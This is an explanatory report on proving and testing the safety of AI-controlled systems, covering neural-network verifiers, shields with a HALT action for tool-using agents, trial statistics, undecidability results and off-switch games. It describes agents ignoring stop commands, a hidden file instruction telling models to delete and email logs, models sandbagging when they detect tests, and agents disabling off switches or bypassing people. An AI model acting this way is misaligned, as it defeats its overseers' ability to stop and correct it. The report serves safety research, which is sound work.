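The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called a ReLU. Suppose the speed is between 18 and 22 m/s, the distance is between 50 and 60 metres, and the requirement is to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The simplest method computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. It gives $n_1$ between 6 and 12 and $n_2$ between 0 and 2, so $u$ is between 2 and 6. The lower bound of 2 is too low to prove the requirement, although the true minimum is 3 and the requirement is met. The bound is too low because the method combines the smallest $n_1$ with the largest $n_2$, and no single speed and distance produce both.

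Splitting the region solves the problem. For speeds from 18 to 20, $n_2$ is always zero and $u$ is between 3 and 5. For speeds from 20 to 22, $u$ is between 3 and 6. Both halves meet the requirement, so the whole region does. Verifiers automate this with branch and bound, which computes bounds, splits the regions where the bounds are too loose, and tries again. Splitting can double the number of cases each time, so it becomes slow for networks with many inputs or many neurons that might be on or off.

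Better bounds reduce the need to split. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, shapes that record how quantities depend on the same underlying variables. Adding these quantities or multiplying them by constants loses no precision. Only a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative requires an approximation, which in the example is true of $n_2$ but not $n_1$.

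To verify a vehicle controlled by a neural network, engineers use the set of possible states to bound the network's commands, then use those commands and the equation of motion to bound the next states, repeating until the deadline. Errors in these bounds can build up quickly. After half a second of braking, interval bounds put the car's speed between 15.25 and 20.5 m/s, a wider range than at the start. The true range has narrowed to between 16 and 19.5 m/s, because the network brakes harder when the car is faster. A method that does not track this relationship may soon produce bounds too wide to prove anything.

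### What the verification competitions solved

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

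α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Second place, with 3,108 problems solved and no wrong answers, went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent.

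| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
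| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The taxiing problems come from a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on a taxiway. Nobody can write down the set of all images a camera might take, so researchers attached a second network that generates images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The researchers approximated this network with simple linear models, which are much easier to combine with an equation of motion, and checked whether the network's output always stayed within a stated margin of the linear models' output. α,β-CROWN proved that it did in 59 of the 60 cases and found a counterexample in the remaining one. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they don't apply to heavy rain if that network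 never generates an image of a taxiway in heavy rain.

The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, some problems took days and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem, and three tools solved them all, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. These results cover the advice given in a set of situations, but they don't show whether two aircraft that follow it will miss each other.

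The safety certificates are more relevant to recovery. Each one is a network that marks out a region of states, and the verifier checks that the region contains no forbidden state and that the vehicle never leaves it. The certificates cover systems described by only two to six quantities, but the proof applies to every state within stated bounds. Six of the 12 certificates were valid.

As with the access-control software at CERN, size alone does not make a problem hard. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are hard because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this problem set, had filtered out most cases with a counterexample, and no tool found one in the rest, so a tool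 that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

Even good tools can disagree. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the tools gave opposite answers to at least one problem, yet neither lost points. The likely explanation is that the rules allow a counterexample to miss the limit by up to 0.0001, because computers round numbers slightly differently. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

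### How far this is from large language models

Nobody has verified a whole large language model in this way. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They checked single layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and of several models with one to two billion parameters. For each layer, they let words in a sentence change to synonyms and bounded the difference between part of the model and a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it.

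Ladner and Althoff want to verify a whole model by chaining such results together. This requires the set of possible outputs from one layer to fit inside the set of inputs checked for the next. At one GPT-2 layer they examined, the checked set was about five times too small. If they instead carry the original set of sentences through the layers, the bounds often become too loose to be useful.

Other researchers ask an easier question, about a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a harmful answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a minimum and a maximum for the probability that an answer meets a requirement, and does so for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The program explores possible answers word by word, starting with the most likely. Suppose it has found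 answers with a total probability of 0.90 in which the model agrees to stop, and others with a total of 0.04 in which it refuses. The probability that the model agrees is then certainly between 0.90 and 0.96, because the unexplored answers have a total probability of 0.06.

That result would hold only for one exact prompt, and changing a word would require a new calculation. It would also cover only what the model writes, not whether the machine stops. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method by sampling prompts, but this makes the guarantee statistical.

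An engineer who lets a language model drive a robot can use run-time assurance to avoid the problem, because the switching condition depends on what the motors can do and not on how the model chooses its actions. An agent that works through software tools has no equation of motion from which to derive such limits, so researchers estimate its reach-avoid sets from data.

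## Statistical certificates and trials with AI agents

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Ali Baheri and Peng Wei treat an agent's language model as an unknown controller that might choose any action, and place a shield between it and its tools. They use logs of past tool calls to calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during a task.

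### The shield and the HALT action

For each combination of yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, the shield lists the types of tool call the agent may make. Every list includes HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. If the agent proposes a forbidden call, the software around it can halt immediately or ask for another proposal.

Four assumptions connect this model to a real agent:

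- The current facts and the next action fix the probabilities of what happens next (the Markov assumption).
- Harm is permanent.
- HALT works from every state in which no harm has happened yet.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model chose it.

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT works without proving it. Their calculation gives HALT only one possible outcome, so even a log in which HALT had failed would not change the certificate. Suppose an agent schedules a script to delete files at midnight, and HALT ends the task at eleven. The script still runs at midnight, even though the task has ended safely in the model.

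If the assumption is true, every state before harm has a path to human control. Only the harmful states lack one, so the limit on the probability of harm also limits the probability of losing that path. This is still only the path property, because the model has no person who can choose HALT. An agent that makes only permitted calls can continue until it runs out of steps.

Leaving the choice to the agent would be risky, because some models have not complied with shutdown instructions in tests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. Engineers could add a stop button that replaces the agent's next call with HALT. This would not weaken the certificate, because it covers every controller that obeys the shield, including an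 agent combined with a person at a button. The engineers would still have to show that the button worked.

A shield also cannot ensure that something happens later. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate of this kind can enforce only rules whose violations always occur at some definite moment, such as Ray's example that an agent must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A gate cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it cannot take back the payment if the confirmation never comes. Similarly, a gate could block every tool call after a stop command, but it could not guarantee that a person eventually gets control.

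### From logs to a worst-case risk

Baheri and Wei estimate what an action does in a given state by counting its outcomes in the logs. They decide in advance how many observations to use for each pair of state and action, and discard any extra ones. Otherwise the sample size could depend on the results, which could bias the estimate. Engineers must also list every possible outcome of an action, including those that never appear in the logs.

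The true probabilities will differ somewhat from the observed ones. The method allows for every set of probabilities within a distance $\beta$ of the estimate, where the distance is the sum of the differences between the individual probabilities, ignoring their signs:

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $k\ge2$ the number of possible outcomes, $R$ the number of pairs of state and action, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that at least one estimate is further off than its $\beta$. With 4,000 observations, three outcomes, 100 pairs and $\delta=0.05$,

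$$\beta=\sqrt{0.0005\times\ln 12{,}000}\approx0.069.$$

Raising the probability of one outcome means lowering others by the same total, so the worst case can shift half of this distance, about 3.4 percentage points, from harmless outcomes to harmful ones. Suppose that in the logs an action was harmless 90% of the time, caused immediate harm 1% of the time, and otherwise led to a state with a 20% risk of later harm. The estimated risk is

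$$0.01+0.09\times0.20=2.8\%,$$

and the worst case is about 6.2%. Four times as many observations would halve $\beta$.

The same formula shows how much testing HALT would need if it were not assumed to work. If HALT could either succeed or fail, 4,000 successful tests in one state would still leave a failure probability of up to 3.2% there.

A program then works backwards from the end of the task, in the same way as the reach-avoid computations for vehicles. Let $\bar V_0(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. For each state that is neither harmful nor halted, it computes

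$$\bar V_{j+1}(s)=\max_{a}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_j(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the permitted actions and $q$ over the probabilities that the logs leave open. This takes the worst permitted action and the worst plausible probabilities at every step. If an action has too few observations, the calculation assumes that its worst listed outcome is certain.

By the theorem, if the four assumptions hold and the lists of outcomes are complete, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, every controller that obeys the shield has a probability of at most $\bar V_T(s_0)$ of causing harm within $T$ steps of the starting state $s_0$. An operator can therefore replace the language model with a newer one without repeating the calculation.

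To build the shield, a program starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the certified risk is within a chosen risk budget. This always succeeds because a shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, again assuming that HALT works.

### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner without entering a block of nine squares in the middle, and 16% of its moves slip. Without a shield, the worst possible controller almost always enters the block within 16 steps.

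With a shield built from 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10%, the certificate gave an upper bound of 7.2% on the risk, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. A controller designed to cause harm caused it in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. In tests with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk always stayed below both the certificate and the budget. However, the first shield forbade about half of the available moves. It would have forbidden only about a quarter if it could have used the discarded observations.

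The second environment is a simulated file system. An agent has to obtain confirmation by reading a file and then write to a protected directory. It causes harm if it gives itself access to that directory before confirmation and then writes or deletes there. It also causes harm if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either of these things. Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from the same logs:

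| Shield | Certified risk | Harm caused by a hostile controller | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the scripted agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Worst-case method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time with any of the shields. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. It certified zero risk because the logs contained no harm, and a hostile controller then caused harm every time. The worst-case method avoided this mistake because engineers had listed the harmful outcomes as possible. If they had left one out, its guarantee would not have held.

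Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind their shield: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models from 2024, each at two settings for how randomly they choose words. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the controllers caused harm in between 0% and 84.7% of their episodes. With it, none caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. The paper gives full figures for five controllers:

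| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, least random | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, least random | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, least random | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

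At the least random setting, the 7-billion-parameter model caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked all 39 deletions that the hidden instruction called for and nothing else. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often because, after the shield blocked its premature attempt to gain access, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call, never completed the task and always ended in HALT.

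These runs are good evidence that the shield blocks what it should, but not that HALT would work in a company's real systems, since Baheri and Wei wrote the sandbox themselves. The models are also far weaker than current ones. The theorem holds however capable the model is, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a harmful route that the list of facts misses, such as writing an innocent-looking script that another program runs later.

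### Testing the list of facts

The Markov assumption fails if the list leaves out something that affects the next state. To look for such gaps, Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as on the current state and action. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 state-action pairs with enough data on the grid, or in any of the 15 in the file system. When they removed the list's record of confirmation, the test detected the dependence in 4 of 7 pairs.

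They conclude that the test can refute a list of facts but "never certify one". It covers only situations that appear in the logs and only the kind of dependence it looks for. When the previous action was also included, no pair on the grid had enough data to test.

If the probabilities for the same facts and action can differ by up to $\eta$ depending on the history, the limit on the risk rises by as much as $T\eta/2$. With ten steps, even $\eta=0.01$ is enough to use up the file system's 5% risk budget. But when Baheri and Wei shuffled the data to remove any real dependence, chance alone produced apparent differences of up to about 0.20, so a dependence large enough to exceed the budget could go unnoticed.

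### An override gate without people

Handing control to a person helps only if the person can use it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. Where the robot shares space with people, the gate requires human approval for riskier actions. It blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, while all of them went ahead without the gate.

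No people took part in the trial. A program decided at random whether each request was approved, so the trial tested whether the gate follows an approval signal. Qin and colleagues say that it did not test human judgement. Their design also lets a person interrupt the robot or take direct control, but this experiment covered only approvals. It does not show whether people would notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

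They might not even get a warning. In the same simulations, the monitor detected 61.3% of violations while the robot was moving, but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The second figure is low partly because that alarm was deliberately switched off in most of the simulated settings.

Studies with real people suggest that human approval is the weak point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Even a perfect gate would stop only about one dangerous command in seven if it relied on such reviewers. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated reviewer,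 which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

Independent studies also suggest that human approval is an unreliable check on agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent. In the group that wrote its own permission rules, the agent carried out 148 actions beyond its task, 133 of which people had individually approved.

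All three studies concern approvals. Someone who approves requests without reading them might still press a stop button if they saw files disappear, but none of the studies measured this.

### What failure-free trials can show

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. That leaves

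$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to test controllers trained by trial and error. With the shield active, the seven controllers ran 1,050 episodes without a failure, which gives an upper limit of about 0.29% on their average failure rate. Each controller ran only 150 of these episodes, so the upper limit for any one of them is about 2%. The pooled result is therefore compatible with one controller that fails 2% of the time and six that never fail.

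Lower limits quickly become expensive:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | nearly 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 5,700 years |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) works out the last case for ordinary software and proposes proving most of a program correct, so that sampling has to cover only the rest. Running trials in parallel also helps. Millions of short software tests may be practical, but millions of tests in which a person takes over a robot would not be.

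A clean record can easily be luck. A system that ignores one stop command in 1,000 has a 35% chance of passing 1,050 trials in a row. Kaur (2026) also points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 1,050 trials were 105 groups of ten variations on the same scenario, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to only about 553 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to roughly 0.54%.

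The number of attempts an agent gets in deployment also matters. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider dangerous tasks with several steps, which might include disabling an off switch. Suppose an agent fails all ten test attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

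### When behaviour depends on the situation

All these limits apply to the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose an agent obeys every stop command except while it is moving a database, and the trials never include such a move. It could pass three million trials and still fail every time an operator tries to stop it during a move. As Kaur explains, a result with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the test conditions to those of real use.

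Testers can reduce this problem by testing each kind of situation separately. If there are ten kinds and no failures in 299 trials of each, or 2,990 in total, testers can rule out a failure rate above 1% in any of them with 95% confidence. If the same number of trials were drawn at random and none failed, testers could rule out an average failure rate above about 0.1%, but the trials might include hardly any of the rarest kind. Separate testing still covers only the situations that testers think of and can create.

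The difference between an average and a guarantee is especially important when failures share a hidden cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a case where a single hidden variable determines the result of every attempt in a series. The same problem could affect a stop button. Suppose an agent ignores 1% of stop commands on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that it ignores three in a row is one in a million. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of being in a state where it ignores every command, the chance is one in 100, and pressing the button again does not help.

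That condition might be whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they detect. If a model obeys stop commands in every test it recognises, more tests of the same kind will only add to its record of passes. Testers also cannot sort the trials by this condition unless they can find out whether the model recognised each test.

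## Theorems on undecidability and on machines that can affect their off switch

Testing can miss a situation in which an agent ignores a stop command. Analyzing the agent's program to determine whether any such situation exists would be better, but computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, limits what such an analysis can determine. Another body of theory deals with incentives, because an agent may gain from removing a path to human control that its designers built and checked.

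### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such an algorithm existed, called Halts. A programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary's own code. Contrary loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so Halts cannot exist.

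Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It covers whether a program ever ignores a stop command, but not whether the program is longer than 1,000 lines, which depends on its text rather than its behaviour.

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Individual cases may still be easy, such as whether a program that only prints one word will stop.

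### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the halting problem to AI. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy blocks its actions whenever they would harm people and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to tell whether a program will cause harm, and they prove that no algorithm can do this for every program:

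1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
2. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
4. An algorithm that could always detect harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only perfect containment. It still allows a strategy that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones. The extreme case is never letting the machine do anything, which Alfonseca and colleagues reject because it would give up the benefits of AI.

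The proof also concerns all programs, while an engineer usually needs an answer about one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, there were about 40 five-state programs that nobody had proved would run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of these in 2024, with a proof checked in Coq. There is still no general method, but people found a proof for every five-state program.

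Alfonseca and colleagues extend an undecidability result about all programs to a single superintelligent one by assuming that it can simulate any other program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes more broadly that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But the ability to run any program makes only some questions about a machine undecidable. For example, a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet we can predict that it will turn off when someone unplugs it and removes its battery.

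### Nayebi's reduction

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a similar result that is closer to governance reachability. It concerns corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch, and creates only other agents that behave in the same way. Nayebi asks whether an algorithm could decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof that none can is short:

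1. Take any program $P$.
2. Build an agent that runs $P$ internally, one step at a time, and otherwise does nothing. Place it in an environment where nothing else happens.
3. If $P$ stops, the agent disables its off switch.
4. The agent violates corrigibility if and only if $P$ stops, so an algorithm that could always predict violations would solve the halting problem.

Nayebi also proves that access to the results of oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems, does not remove this limit.

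The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, either of two versions of governance reachability, the path property and bounded-time control. For the path property, the agent ignores every command while $P$ runs and hands control to a person when $P$ stops, so a path to human control exists if and only if $P$ stops. For bounded-time control, the agent obeys commands within four steps until $P$ stops and ignores them after that.

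A search can still confirm some failures. If an agent can break a four-step deadline, a program that simulates every possible run will eventually find a run that breaks it. Failures of the path property are harder to confirm, because a search through an infinite system may never establish that no path leads from a given state back to human control.

### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept these theorems but argue that designers can start with components proven to have a property, rather than with an arbitrary program, and combine them only in ways that preserve that property. Earlier examples in supervisory control and Petri nets also depend on restricting the class of systems.

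Melo and colleagues' main proposal is to build AI systems that always stop. A basic neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. An input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values, so a program could in principle check the output for each one, although state explosion usually makes this hopeless in practice.

Agents lose this guarantee because they run in loops. Developers usually limit how much text a language model can write in one answer, but the program around it may call the model any number of times. A counter that ends the whole task after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee.

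One objection is that every real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is always decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that a single megabit of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. They suggest aiming for a bound more like $2^{80}$, but checking that many cases at a billion per second would still take about 38 million years.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. A program that disables its off switch and then stops still meets the halting guarantee. Humans may also be unable to control a halted system, as with the frozen robot arm from the packing plant, which nobody could command.

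They also suggest a reward that falls over time, so that continuing eventually stops being worthwhile. This works only if the trained system pursues that reward. A counter in separate hardware would stop the system whatever it was pursuing, as long as the system could not reset the counter.

They also propose a filter that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. Like the gates in *The Two Boundaries*, the filter doesn't have to predict what the program will do later. But someone still has to write a test that recognises a harmful output, and a series of outputs could cause harm even if each one passes.

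Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted programs are not an answer for superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and information about the whole world. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program, but argues that the case that matters is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

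They may be right that nobody will ever verify everything such a system does, but a guarantee of human control may not require that. Engineers could instead verify the components that carry out a stop command, as they do in run-time assurance for vehicles, as long as the AI cannot disable or bypass them. It is a serious question whether a superintelligence could do so, perhaps by persuading someone to help, and undecidability theorems do not resolve it.

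### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi's solution is to check only a fixed number of steps, $H$. The theorem states that a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether an agent's probability of violating corrigibility within $H$ steps is exactly zero. The algorithm simulates the agent and its environment many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4.

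With enough runs, this test can distinguish an agent that never violates corrigibility from one that does so more than a quarter of the time, but it can miss smaller risks, so it does not establish that the probability of a violation is zero. Suppose an agent disables its off switch in 10% of runs. Even without the added noise, the chance that 100 runs include 25 or more violations is less than 1 in 10,000, so the agent would almost always pass.

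Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the theorem. Suppose an agent picks 100 yes-or-no values at random and disables its switch only if they solve a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the probability of a violation is $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$, so simulations will almost never reveal it. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can do this for every such puzzle.

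An auditor could get a weaker but valid guarantee by rejecting any agent that violates corrigibility even once. The limits for failure-free trials would then apply, but only to the simulated environment and the first $H$ steps, so an agent that disabled its switch at step $H+1$ would pass. Nayebi also suggests that developers could withhold a model's weights from the auditor, but in the proof the auditor runs the simulations alone and would need the agent's code.

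### The off-switch game

Whether an agent disables its off switch may depend on what it gains by doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure whether a planned action would. The robot can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off.

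Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person if it helps and −10 if it harms, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot is 60% sure that the action helps, acting immediately is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only if it helps, which is worth $0.6\times10=6$ on average. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch alone.

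The result changes if the person sometimes makes mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action helps | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting, person never wrong | Value of waiting, person wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot gains by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as making most of their mistakes when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. They don't think a robot should always defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

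The game does not guarantee human control, because an overconfident robot makes the same calculation as one that is right to be confident. A robot that is wrongly 95% sure would override a person who is right 90% of the time. The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. If waiting for an answer lost the robot 1 point, the robot that was 95% sure would act immediately even if the person never made mistakes.

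### When the machine and the person know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may gain by bypassing a perfectly rational person, even if both want the same outcome.

In one of their examples, an AI has code that should delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

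| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. The person's best plan is then to let the code run on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth $(-1+5)/4=1$ on average. The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This raises the average to $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$, the best the two can do without talking to each other.

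The AI can solve this problem by telling the person which type of code it has. The person can then allow only the two good combinations, which is worth $(3+5)/4=2$, and the AI has no reason to bypass them. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it observes never loses by waiting. When communication is limited, however, allowing the AI one more possible message makes it wait less often in some games.

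Giving the person more information can also reduce their control if the AI simply maximises a shared benefit. In an example with three operating systems, the AI always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the best joint plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person can no longer stop that code.

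### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for bringing one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

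Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms, differ in this respect. Both estimate an action's value from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action. For the next action, Q-learning uses the best one available, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes.

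Suppose the immediate reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best next action has a value of 10, but an operator forces the agent to take one with a value of 2. Q-learning updates its estimate towards $0.9\times10=9$, as if the interruption hadn't happened. Sarsa updates towards $0.9\times2=1.8$, so it learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with an action its own policy would have chosen.

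Orseau and Armstrong's definition allows the agent to ignore some interruptions, as long as the probability that it obeys rises towards 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2017)*, which extends the idea to several agents, explains that constant interruptions could prevent agents from learning the best behaviour. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the probability of ignoring an interruption can be $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With natural logarithms, that is still about 7% after a million steps, a failure rate that would make an emergency stop useless for control within a bounded time.

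Their results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. If any of those states is human-controlled, this assumption already implies the path property. The theorems show that an agent need not learn to avoid interruptions, but not that a path to human control exists. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their results extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers mostly use such methods to train large language models by reinforcement learning.

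### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent can leave its off switch intact and still manipulate the person who might press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of ending the conversation, or open a new window after the user closes the first. They define three conditions that together rule out such behaviour:

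- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, even in situations where the person would not normally make that request.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that continuing would be worse on average.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average, compared with a neutral outcome.

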